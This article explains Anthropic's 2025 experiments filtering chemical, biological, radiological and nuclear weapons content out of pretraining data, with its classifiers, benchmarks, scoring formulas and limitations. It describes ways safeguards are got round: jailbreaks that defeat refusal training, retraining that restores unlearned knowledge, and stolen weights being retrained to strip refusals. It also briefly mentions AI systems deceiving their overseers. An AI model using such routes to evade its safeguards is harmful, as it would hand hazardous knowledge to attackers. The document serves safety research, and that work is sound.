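# Anthropic's experiments with filtering weapons-related content out of pretraining data

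## What was filtering meant to achieve?

Pretraining data filtering is a way to limit what a language model learns by leaving certain documents out of its training text. A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its development, the model processes a very large body of documents, and its numerical parameters, called weights, shift gradually so that its predictions improve. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has experimented with filtering to keep information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons out of this stage.

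Anthropic published its results on its Alignment Science blog on August 19, 2025, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues. The researchers used a classifier, a program that sorts documents, to find and remove harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material, then pretrained models from scratch on what remained. They reported that accuracy above chance on a test of hazardous knowledge fell by 33%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. The post is a short write-up of Anthropic's research on its own models, so readers depend on the company's account for the details of the experiment.

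### How a model comes to hold hazardous facts

A language model learns facts because they help it predict text. In biology textbooks, the words "mitochondria are the powerhouse of the" almost always come before "cell", and a model trained on enough such sentences gives "cell" a high probability. The same weights later produce the right answer when a student asks what mitochondria do. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* that the large models of the time had trained on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites, and had therefore been exposed to extensive information on specialised subjects.

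Pretraining text collected from across the internet includes some dangerous information about weapons. Chen and colleagues were concerned that it could help people with only basic technical backgrounds develop weapons of mass destruction.

After pretraining, developers train the model further to behave as an assistant, and usually to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training changes how the model responds to requests but does not remove what it learned in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group EleutherAI about a separate filtering project, describes refusal training and input filters as ways of suppressing knowledge, and contrasts them with never teaching it to the model.

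Filtering aims to produce a model that lacks knowledge about weapons, rather than one that has the knowledge but is trained to refuse to share it. Suppose a developer wants a model not to give away the ending of a detective novel. One version trains on the novel and hundreds of reviews, and is then trained to decline questions about the ending. Another version never trains on the novel or anything written about it. Neither reveals the ending to a user who asks directly. But a user who finds a wording that gets past the refusal will get the ending from the first version and only a guess from the second.

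### Anthropic's policy and ASL-3

The experiment was also connected to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, first issued in September 2023. The version in force when the post appeared, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), set out Capability Thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. A model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic must then apply the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, which combines protections against misuse by customers with protections against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution,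 before it had determined whether the model needed it. The weaker ASL-2 Standard had covered all earlier models.

Filtering is not one of the ASL-3 measures. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still carries its October 2024 plan for the deployment side of the standard, which has four layers: controls on who gets access, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for responding to newly found ways around the safeguards. All four work on a model that already exists. Chen and colleagues were therefore exploring a measure the policy did not ask for, though they presented it as serving the policy's aim of limiting the spread of harmful information. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and in the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), ASL-3 now names the protections already in place and is no longer a template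 for future ones.

### Why act before training?

The case for filtering starts from the weakness of the alternatives, the most familiar of which is training models to refuse harmful requests. Users have repeatedly found jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally decline. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave jailbreaks as their reason for doubting that refusal training was enough in *The WMDP Benchmark*. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it wrote that it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and that it would have to keep adapting its defences. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work systematically and let an attacker extract long chains of useful information.

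If someone stole a Claude model's weights, they would not get the classifiers that monitor it, which run separately on Anthropic's systems. The thief could also retrain the model to remove its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers who can modify the weights of publicly released models can efficiently bring out harmful behaviour. The stolen model would keep any hazardous knowledge it had learned in pretraining, but it would still lack whatever filtering had kept it from learning. Chen and colleagues did not make this argument about theft, but it follows from Anthropic's description of its security measures.

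The risk of theft is probably the less important argument for filtering against the CBRN-3 threat. In a note on the May 2025 revision of its policy, Anthropic explained that this threat involves large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and judged that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft.

The first technical reason Chen and colleagues give for filtering concerns unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model that has already acquired it. Unlearning would seem to take less compute than filtering, because a developer can apply it to an existing model without repeating pretraining. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning methods, sorts them into two families. Some change the weights, for example by running training in reverse on the unwanted material so that the model gets worse at predicting it, while training normally on other material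 to protect its general ability. These methods can still damage that ability. Others leave the weights alone and alter the model's input, internal signals or output while it is running, which may hide the knowledge without removing it.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether the weight-changing methods really remove information. They took facts that an unlearning method was supposed to have erased and split them into two halves, neither of which could be worked out from the other. They assumed an attacker had the first half, trained the model on it, and then tested the model on the second half. If the method had erased the second half, training on unrelated facts should not bring it back. Yet the training recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had shown before unlearning. The information had stayed in the weights,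 and a little training made it accessible again.

They also found that unlearning can look more robust when experimenters test it on facts the model learned in a short extra round of training than on facts from pretraining. This matters for Anthropic's concerns because models learn most of their biology and chemistry in pretraining. Roger worked at Anthropic, and Chen and colleagues cited the study, along with a 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues, as grounds for addressing the problem in the pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) similarly argued that patterns from toxic and other unsafe content are hard to remove once a model has learned them.

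Not all the evidence counted against unlearning. Li and colleagues introduced their own method in 2024 and reported that neither adversarial prompts nor linear probing, a technique for reading information off a model's internal signals, could recover what it had removed. This need not conflict with Deeb and Roger's finding, because Li and colleagues tried to extract knowledge without changing the model, while Deeb and Roger retrained it. Retraining is a stronger attack, and anyone who has the weights can attempt it.

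Li and colleagues traced the idea of filtering to work from 2021 and objected that a user who can train a model further can put the missing knowledge back. They preferred unlearning partly for that reason, since a company that sells access to its model can apply unlearning after a customer's extra training and before the customer uses the result. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would undo their filter, and left the question to future work.

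The researchers also considered a related method, conditional training, in which developers keep the harmful documents but label each one, then use the labels to steer the finished model away from that kind of text. They distinguished it from filtering because the model still learns the harmful material, which a jailbreak might bring out. The post focused on misuse, but at the end they suggested that filtering might also help against models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, for instance by removing research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its overseers.

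### How researchers measure what a model has learned

A developer who filters pretraining data needs evidence that the model has lost the hazardous knowledge and kept the useful knowledge. Chen and colleagues used two public tests and a more general measure to check this.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a test of hazardous knowledge that Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has several thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A question might ask which kind of laboratory assay measures a certain property of a virus. Li and colleagues left out the most dangerous information because publishing it would help an attacker. The questions instead cover earlier steps, neighbouring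 subjects and individual components, which serve as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge.

According to Li and colleagues, a model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with a weapon, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. Anthropic's filter was aimed at all four kinds of CBRN weapon, but WMDP has no radiological or nuclear section, so it can test only the filter's effect on chemical and biological knowledge.

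MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the test of harmless knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues assembled nearly 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, mostly from practice exams and other free sources. One of the easier questions is how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100. Each question also has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. In 2020 the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored near chance on MMLU, while the largest scored 43.9%. Non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 90%.

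Researchers still use WMDP and MMLU together. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, counts an unlearning method as successful if it lowers a model's WMDP score and leaves its MMLU score roughly unchanged. Chen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to filtering. They paid particular attention to MMLU's chemistry and biology questions because those are closest to the material they were removing, and a filter that removed too much would be most likely to lower scores on them.

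Neither test covers everything a model does, and for ordinary prose and computer code Chen and colleagues measured perplexity. Perplexity expresses how badly a text surprises a model. The model assigns a probability to each piece of text that actually comes next, and the calculation combines these probabilities into one number:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

Here N is the number of pieces in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece at position i. If a model gives the word "mat" a probability of one half after "the cat sat on the", its perplexity on that word is 2. If it gives "mat" a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every piece with certainty. Measuring perplexity requires only text, not exam questions, so it is a convenient way to notice a general loss of ability that a quiz might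 miss.

### Classifiers and thresholds

No one can read all the training text of a large model, so a filter depends on a classifier. A spam filter, for example, scores each incoming email for how closely it resembles junk and moves the email out of the inbox if the score is high enough. A pretraining filter scores documents for harmfulness in the same way before training starts, and removes those that score above a threshold.

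Chen and colleagues described the aim as the largest possible drop on tests of harmful ability together with the smallest possible drop on tests of harmless ability. With a high threshold, the filter removes only the documents that look most plainly harmful and misses some dangerous ones. With a low threshold, it catches more of the dangerous documents but also discards material on infectious disease or industrial chemistry that a student or a doctor would want the model to have learned. They trained models at several thresholds to see how each one affected both kinds of ability.

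How good that trade-off can be depends on how well harmful knowledge can be separated from harmless knowledge. Li and colleagues described a range from general biology, which everybody wants to keep, through expert-level virology to weapons, with no sharp border. Much of the middle is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves legitimate research and could help an attacker. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this before presenting any results, and called it an open question how far a developer can target harmful information by intervening in the data.

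## How did Anthropic decide which documents were harmful?

Chen and colleagues treated deciding what to remove as a binary classification problem, in which every document was either harmful or harmless. They had no documents already labelled this way, and a pretraining corpus is so large that even a modest amount of computation per document adds up. They tried methods ranging from searching for listed words to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model that Anthropic released in 2024, to judge documents.

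### A written definition of harm

Anthropic finally used a "finetuned constitutional classifier" to filter its training data. A constitution here is a list of plain-language rules about which content is forbidden and which is allowed. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a particular task. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had described the approach seven months earlier, in *Constitutional Classifiers*, as a way to build classifiers that check conversations with a finished Claude model. Chen and colleagues did not publish the constitution behind their own filter, but referred readers to the earlier paper's example, which covers only chemical weapons.

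That example has two lists. The harmful list covers conversations about the most tightly controlled chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. It names the stages at which help would matter, from acquiring ingredients to delivering a finished weapon, and also covers ways around export controls and suppliers' checks on orders. The harmless list is much longer. It includes common medicines, the chemistry of cooking, school laboratory procedures, very vague information about chemical weapons and gardening advice. It also includes unrelated crimes, such as counterfeiting money and hacking into hospitals. The classifier is meant to recognise only chemical-weapons content, and without such entries it might learn to flag anything criminal. A pretraining filter built from this constitution would therefore leave counterfeiting instructions in the corpus.

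To train a classifier from the lists, Sharma and colleagues needed labelled examples. They prompted a helpful-only model, a language model not trained to refuse harmful requests, to write questions across all the categories and then answer them. Another language model removed accidental refusals, which would otherwise have trained the classifier to label refusals as harmful. They then added translations and paraphrases of the examples, along with a fixed pool of ordinary harmless queries. A contractor supplied these queries, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on all of this data.

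A language model can classify text because classification can be framed as predicting the next word. For requests from users, Sharma and colleagues placed each text inside a template that ended with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was" and trained the model to complete it with a verdict. The probability the model gives to the harmful verdict is the score. For answers from Claude, they instead added an output layer that gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word), so that the system can stop an answer partway through. Documents don't need to be stopped partway through, but Chen and colleagues did not specify which design they used for them.

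Sharma and colleagues found in the earlier paper that adding synthetic examples from the harmless list to the training data improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, even though the data already included the ordinary harmless pool. Classifiers also did better when built from a model fresh out of pretraining than from a finished assistant. The researchers suspected that assistant training had given the model its own notion of harm, for example that all talk of explosives is dangerous, which clashed with the constitution's narrower definition. Larger classifiers outperformed smaller ones.

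For the filter, though, Chen and colleagues chose a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, itself one of Anthropic's smaller products. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Trains 6 CBRN Classifiers* (2025), a market-news report of an Anthropic announcement on X, identified it as a small model from the Claude 3 Sonnet series. The source is weak, but its claim is consistent with the earlier paper, in which the researchers trained classifiers from five sizes of model in that series.

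### Asking a large model directly

The prompted constitutional classifier involved no extra training. Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the constitution in its instructions and asked it to flag content that broke the rules. They also tried a second version whose constitution focused on a different aspect of CBRN, which they did not specify.

Prompting lets researchers change the definition of harm by editing the prompt. Fine-tuning takes longer to set up, but the resulting classifier can be much smaller, and researchers can correct its mistakes by adding training examples. Sharma and colleagues had compared the two approaches as protection against jailbreaks and found that classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku did better than a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap but did not close it.

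### Comparing two models' predictions

Another method, holdout loss, needs no explicit definition of harm. Chen and colleagues built a "canary model" specialised in harmful CBRN material and compared its perplexity on each document with that of an ordinary base model. If the canary model found the document much easier to predict, the document probably resembled the harmful material. The comparison amounts to a subtraction:

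score = loss under the base model − loss under the canary model

Loss here is the average of −log p over the pieces of the document, which is the logarithm of perplexity. A document with a perplexity of 30 under the base model and 12 under the canary model would score log 30 − log 12, or about 0.9. A copyright notice that appears on millions of web pages might have a perplexity of 2 under both models, so its score would be zero. The method compares the two models because a low perplexity under the canary model alone could mean that the text is easy for any model to predict.

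The idea came from Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), who used it in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* to speed up training by choosing the most useful examples. They trained a small auxiliary model on data held back from the main run, then subtracted its loss on each example from the main model's loss. An example that the main model had already learned scored low, and so did one with a wrong label, because both models had a high loss on it. On a large set of clothing photographs from the web, the method reached a target accuracy in 18 times fewer steps than random selection. The method trained on the highest-scoring examples, whereas a harmfulness filter removes them.

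Chen and colleagues made the canary model in two ways. They either finetuned a base model on harmful documents or put harmful documents in the prompt of a helpful-only model, so that it would predict similar text more easily without any change to its weights. Both versions used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and so needed a lot of compute, especially as the method needs predictions from two models for each document. Compute had been less of a problem in the original work, where a small auxiliary model with only 62% accuracy was good enough.

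### Counting words

The remaining methods are far simpler. FastText is a text classifier that researchers at Facebook introduced in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016). It gives each word a short list of numbers, which it adjusts during training. To classify a text, it averages the numbers for all the words and passes the result to a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. An average ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average. To recover some of the order, FastText also gives numbers to bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words. The two sentences then have different averages, because only the first contains "dog bit". In tests on sorting reviews and similar texts, bigrams raised accuracy by 1 to 4%.

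FastText's main advantage is speed. Joulin and colleagues trained it on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary multicore processor, and it sorted half a million sentences among some 312,000 categories in less than a minute. Its accuracy on those tests often matched that of much slower neural networks. Chen and colleagues trained a bigram version on labelled harmful and harmless text, and estimated that it needed orders of magnitude less compute than their small language model. But because it relies on counts of words and word pairs, it has little basis for telling apart documents with similar vocabulary, such as a hospital's guide to treating nerve-agent poisoning and a guide to making the agent.

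String matching on named entities was the method that needed the least computation. The researchers compiled a list of names connected with CBRN harm and had a program search each document for them. They scored each document by the density of listed names, so five names in 500 words would score ten times higher than five in 5,000 words. This keeps a long history book from scoring highly because of one passing mention, but the program can't distinguish a news report about an attack from instructions for one, or catch a dangerous document that uses none of the listed names.

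| Method | What the score depends on | Model behind it | Relative cost | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned constitutional | Training on labelled examples | Small model | Affordable for the whole corpus | 0.94 |
| Prompted constitutional | Written rules in the prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Far higher | 0.96 |
| Prompted constitutional, version 2 | Rules on another aspect of CBRN | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Far higher | Below 0.94 |
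| Holdout loss, finetuned | Gap between base model and trained canary model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Far higher | Below 0.94 |
| Holdout loss, prompted | Gap between base model and prompted canary model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Far higher | Below 0.94 |
| FastText | Average over words and word pairs | Linear classifier | Orders of magnitude below the small model | Below 0.94 |
| Named entities | Density of listed names | None | Lowest | Not measured |

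Chen and colleagues wrote that they had experimented with six methods, but they listed five entries containing seven variants and did not explain the count. The count is six if the second prompted version is treated as a separate method and the two forms of holdout loss as one. It also matches the number of variants that received an F1 score. Blockchain.News repeated the number without listing the methods.

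### A test set written by Claude

To compare the classifiers, the researchers had Claude write documents so that they would know the correct labels. For the harmless documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge. For the harmful ones, a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered CBRN questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers left out the string matcher because they had designed it to catch only certain kinds of harm.

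The F1 score combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. A perfect classifier scores 1. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, a classifier that flags every document has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. The ordinary average of the two is 0.75, but the F1 is 0.67.

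The prompted classifier scored highest, at 0.96, and the finetuned one came second, at 0.94. Both scores are high, but the 0.02 gap is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not report how many documents the test contained or how many false positives and false negatives each classifier produced.

The test set was also easier and narrower than the real task. Its documents were all answers to exam questions, written by versions of Claude. A pretraining corpus contains forum threads, patents, badly scanned papers and much else that Claude would not write. The prompted classifier did best on this synthetic test but failed to help in the training runs. The researchers suggested that real pretraining documents might differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also suggested that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, while a model trained on labelled examples can learn distinctions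 that written rules miss.

The harmless half of the test contained few very difficult cases, and results from Sharma and colleagues suggest how much this could matter. Their chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers attributed the difference to the classifiers' limited scientific understanding and found that larger classifiers made fewer such errors. Those classifiers checked conversations, not documents, so the percentages do not transfer directly to Anthropic's filter. But a filter tested only against answers to MMLU questions could seem much better at telling harmful text from harmless text than it would be on research papers.

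The F1 scores don't measure how well a classifier detects radiological or nuclear material, because the harmful test examples came from WMDP, which leaves those topics out. WMDP is also only a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so a classifier could score well by recognising advanced virology in general.

The researchers also used WMDP to measure whether filtering had worked. They therefore compared classifiers partly by how well they recognised answers to WMDP questions, and judged the filtered models by how badly they answered WMDP questions. This overlap is less direct than training on the test, because by their account the finetuned classifier learned from its own labelled examples and WMDP supplied documents only for checking it. Still, a classifier that recognises WMDP-like text well is more likely to lower WMDP scores than to remove dangerous knowledge that the benchmark does not cover.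 The researchers also used MMLU's science questions twice, first as the source of harmless test documents and later to measure the damage to useful knowledge. Documents chosen by outside experts, with no link to either benchmark, would have made a more independent check.

### Why the second-best classifier scanned the corpus

Chen and colleagues judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to run on the entire pretraining corpus, so they used the small finetuned classifier. Scoring a document takes only a forward pass, in which a model processes the text and produces predictions. Training also takes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that the forward pass uses at most a third of the compute for both passes. If compute rises in proportion to model size, scanning a corpus with a classifier as large as the model in training could add up to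 a third to the compute used for training. A classifier three times that size could use as much compute as the training itself, while one a hundredth of the size would add about a third of 1%.

The researchers also tried combining the finetuned classifier, which takes little compute, with other methods. One combination, which they called a two-step classifier, ran the finetuned classifier first and the prompted one second. The usual purpose of this arrangement is to save compute, since the more demanding classifier has to process only the documents that the first one flags. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same saving in a later system for checking conversations, where the first classifier can raise more false alarms because a stronger one re-examines whatever it flags. In a filter of this kind, the second step can clear harmless documents that the first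 step flagged, but it cannot find harmful ones that the first step missed.

The other combination, which Chen and colleagues called "parallel flagging", used the finetuned classifier and the list of named entities. The name suggests that both methods examined every document and that a flag from either was enough. Such a filter can catch documents that one method misses, but it also includes the false alarms of both. Neither combination beat the finetuned classifier alone in the training runs, and Anthropic chose the single classifier.

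### Rare documents and false alarms

The share of removed documents that are harmful depends on how common harmful documents are in the corpus, a figure Anthropic has not published. An F1 of 0.94 therefore does not mean that 94% of the documents a filter removes are harmful. As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.94.

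If 1 document in 1,000 were harmful, a collection of 100,000 would contain 100 harmful documents and 99,900 harmless ones. The classifier would catch 94 of the harmful documents and wrongly flag 6% of the harmless ones, or 5,994. Only 94 of the 6,088 flagged documents, about 1.5%, would be harmful. The same classifier would therefore have an F1 of about 0.03 on this collection.

When harmful documents are rare, the false alarm rate matters more than the last few points of recall. Suppose a higher threshold caught only 70% of harmful documents but flagged only 1 in 2,000 harmless ones. The filter would flag about 120 documents, 70 of them harmful. It would miss 24 more harmful documents than before but remove over 5,900 fewer harmless ones. The threshold with the best F1 on a balanced test set may therefore be a poor choice for a real corpus. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.939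 after comparing trained models at several settings, so the choice did not rely on the synthetic test. They did not report what share of the corpus it removed.

The 6% in the illustration is probably too pessimistic for the web as a whole. The harmless test documents were all about chemistry and biology, and most web pages are about neither, so a filter is far less likely to flag them by mistake. The errors would be concentrated in the sciences. A filter could wrongly remove a quarter of all advanced chemistry texts, and its overall error rate would still look negligible if it removed only 1 in 1,000 ordinary pages. Scoring whole documents also removes more harmless text, since one dangerous passage can cause a long textbook to be discarded. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead.

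Chen and colleagues read samples of the documents that the classifier had flagged and found that these matched the harmful CBRN information they wanted to remove. If only 1.5% of flagged documents had been harmful, as in the illustration, a reviewer who read 100 of them would have found one or two harmful ones. The review therefore suggests that precision on the real corpus was far better, unless the reviewers read only the highest-scoring documents or accepted anything on a related subject. The researchers did not report the size of the sample, how they drew it or the threshold they applied.

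To find the harmful documents a filter has missed, someone has to read the documents it let through, which is very slow when harmful documents are rare. In the illustration, 6 harmful documents remain among the 93,912 that the classifier did not flag, so a reviewer would find about one for every 16,000 documents read.

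## How were the filtered and unfiltered models compared, and what changed?

Chen and colleagues could check that their filter removed the right kind of material by reading flagged documents, but they had to train models to find out whether removing it made a difference. A model can still learn from a dangerous document that the filter misses, and this may show in the model's test answers even if no reviewer finds the document.

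### Paired training runs

The researchers pretrained models from scratch in pairs, one on unfiltered data and the other on data from which the classifier had removed every document it scored above the threshold.

Chen and colleagues built the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. If they had only deleted the flagged documents, the filtered model would have trained on less text, which can lower its scores for reasons unrelated to weapons. For example, if the unfiltered dataset had a million documents and the filter flagged 2% of everything it scanned, the researchers could scan about 1,020,400 documents, discard about 20,400 and train on the remaining million.

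Other documents therefore take the place of the flagged ones. If the filter mostly removes scientific text and the replacements are ordinary web pages, the filtered model trains on less science. EleutherAI tried to prevent this in one version of its experiment. In a short final stage of training, it replaced the removed documents with ones that contained blocklisted words but that a second classifier had labeled harmless, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Chen and colleagues did not describe what was in their larger pool.

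Datasets with equal numbers of examples can also contain different amounts of text. If each example is a whole document, replacing long research papers with short web pages gives the filtered model less text to train on. This would not happen if each example were a passage of fixed length, but Anthropic does not specify in its post which it used. EleutherAI trained all its models on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the filtered models' data to reach that total.

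Changing the threshold or the classifier changes the training data, so each setting needed another model trained from scratch.

### The tests and the two scores

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with questions from WMDP. They measured harmless abilities with MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, MMLU as a whole, and tests of maths, code and prose. As they had expected, an overly aggressive filter reduced performance most in chemistry and biology.

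For the multiple-choice tests they used top-1 few-shot accuracy. The prompt starts with a few sample questions and their answers, and the model's highest-ranked option counts as its answer. They then compared the two models in a pair with this formula:

score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

Chance is 25% on both WMDP and MMLU. If the unfiltered model got 45% of MMLU questions right and the filtered model got 44%, the score would be (44 − 25) / (45 − 25), or 0.95. A score of 1 means the two models did equally well, 0 means the filtered model did no better than guessing, and anything above 1 means it did better than the unfiltered model. Dividing 44 by 45 would give 0.98, which makes the loss look smaller because it counts the answers both models could get right by guessing.

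The formula magnifies noise when the unfiltered model's accuracy is close to chance. One point of accuracy moves the score by 0.05 when that model is at 45%, but by 0.11 when it is at 33.7%, its actual accuracy on WMDP.

A model can also score above random guessing without any relevant knowledge. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. To reduce this problem, it tested its models on the 868 biology questions left after removing those that three other language models could answer from the options alone. Chen and colleagues measured both models' accuracy relative to 25%, the score expected from random guessing. If some of the accuracy above that level came from patterns in the options, filtering would not have removed it, and their measure would understate how much knowledge the filtered model had lost.

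For prose and code they used perplexity, where a lower number is better:

score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity)

If filtering raised a model's perplexity on code from 10 to 10.5, the ratio would be 1.05 and the score 0.95. Subtracting the ratio from 2 makes higher scores better, as on the multiple-choice tests, and keeps 1 as the score for no change. A 0.95 on code is not the same size of loss as a 0.95 on MMLU, because a score of 0 means doubled perplexity on code but guessing on MMLU.

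### Three filters, one of which backfired

Chen and colleagues first compared the finetuned classifier alone with the two combinations built on it. Adding the list of named entities did not consistently improve the trade-off between reducing CBRN knowledge and preserving knowledge of harmless science. The researchers suggested that the classifier was already catching much of the harmful material that contained those names.

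Adding the prompted classifier as a second step left the models' CBRN scores slightly higher than without any filtering. The researchers thought that this classifier, though the best on the synthetic test, might have performed poorly on real documents or with a definition of harm given only in a prompt.

That could explain why the filter missed harmful documents, but it does not easily explain a rise. At any given threshold, a typical two-step filter removes only documents that the finetuned classifier would have removed alone. Even a very poor second step should therefore leave the model about where it would have been with no filter.

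EleutherAI's results suggest that a second check lets too much through, which could also explain the weak effect. EleutherAI compared a simple blocklist with a blocklist followed by a classifier that re-examined each flagged document. On two tests of biological-threat knowledge, the unfiltered model averaged 39.7%, compared with 29.9% for the blocklist alone and 30.5% with the second check. On general tests, the average was 55.5% with the blocklist alone and 57.4% with the second check. EleutherAI attributed the pattern to the second check, which removes fewer harmless documents but also misses more harmful ones.

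Both filters worked in EleutherAI's experiment, and the difference between them was small. But its second classifier cleared a document only if it scored below about 0.01 for harmfulness. When EleutherAI raised that cut-off to 0.5, the two-step filter removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cleared documents as readily, Anthropic's two-step filter may have removed too little to have much effect.

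The prompted classifier may also have applied its rules well, and WMDP may have been the wrong test of it. Li and colleagues left the most dangerous knowledge out of WMDP and included subjects such as the techniques virologists use to reconstruct viruses. A large model given a written definition of weapons content might reasonably allow a review article on those techniques. The filter would then remove weapons instructions but keep most of what WMDP tests. Some evidence against this explanation is that the prompted classifier recognised Claude's answers to WMDP questions as harmful. But each of those documents answered a single exam question, and a fact that stands out there may be only one line in a long article.

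Neither explanation accounts for scores above the unfiltered level. If the two-step filter removed mainly news reports about chemical attacks, which contain little laboratory science, some of the replacement documents could have been more useful for answering WMDP questions. A slight rise could also be noise, because the researchers' margin of 0.4 points on their main WMDP result corresponds to about 0.05 on the relative score. Reading the documents that the first classifier flagged and the second cleared would help distinguish these possibilities, but Chen and colleagues did not report doing so.

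### The chosen filter

With the finetuned classifier alone, at the chosen threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7±0.4% to 30.8±0.4%. Anthropic's formula converts this to a score of (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.67, and the headline 33% reduction is the difference between that score and 1.

| Test | Measure | Result at the 0.939 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Accuracy above chance | 33.7% to 30.8%, a score of 0.67 |
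| MMLU chemistry and biology | Accuracy above chance | No significant drop |
| MMLU | Accuracy above chance | No significant drop |
| Prose | Perplexity | No significant drop |
| Code | Perplexity | No significant drop |
| Maths | Not specified | No significant drop |

Across the range of thresholds, filtering did not seem to hurt four of the five harmless abilities. The exception was maths, where filtering lowered the score at some thresholds and raised it at others. The researchers attributed this to noisier results, which is a reasonable explanation because there is no obvious reason why removing weapons documents would improve a model's maths. If the maths test was multiple-choice and the models scored near chance, the scoring formula would have made the noise worse.

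"No significant drop" means that any loss was too small to distinguish from chance variation, so there may still have been one. Small losses are hardest to rule out on narrower tests such as the chemistry and biology questions, which are also where a loss is most likely. The result there may depend on which MMLU subjects Chen and colleagues counted as biology, and they did not list them. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method, scores on college biology held up but scores on virology fell sharply. EleutherAI left virology out of its test of harmless biology because the subject overlaps so much with WMDP.

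The researchers also picked the threshold after comparing results at several settings. When results are noisy, the best-looking setting is often partly lucky and tends to do a little worse when the experiment is repeated. Training a new pair of models at the chosen threshold of 0.939 would show how much of the result holds up, but the post does not mention doing this, and the ±0.4 margins do not account for how the threshold was chosen. The choice is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the 2.9-point gap is about seven times the margin on either accuracy, but it could have made the figures on both sides of the trade-off look better than they should.

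### What the post leaves out

Five days before Anthropic's post appeared, Stella Biderman, one of the EleutherAI researchers, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had the resources to do this kind of research but kept the details of pretraining private for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. When EleutherAI announced its results, it wrote that no model provider had disclosed its filtering method, how much data it removed or a precise measure of the effect on its models' capabilities.

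Chen and colleagues went some way towards filling that gap. They described their classifiers and measured the effect with paired models, but several details are missing:

- They gave the size of the models only as "medium", with no number of parameters.
- They did not publish the number of training tokens. EleutherAI reported both figures for its models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.
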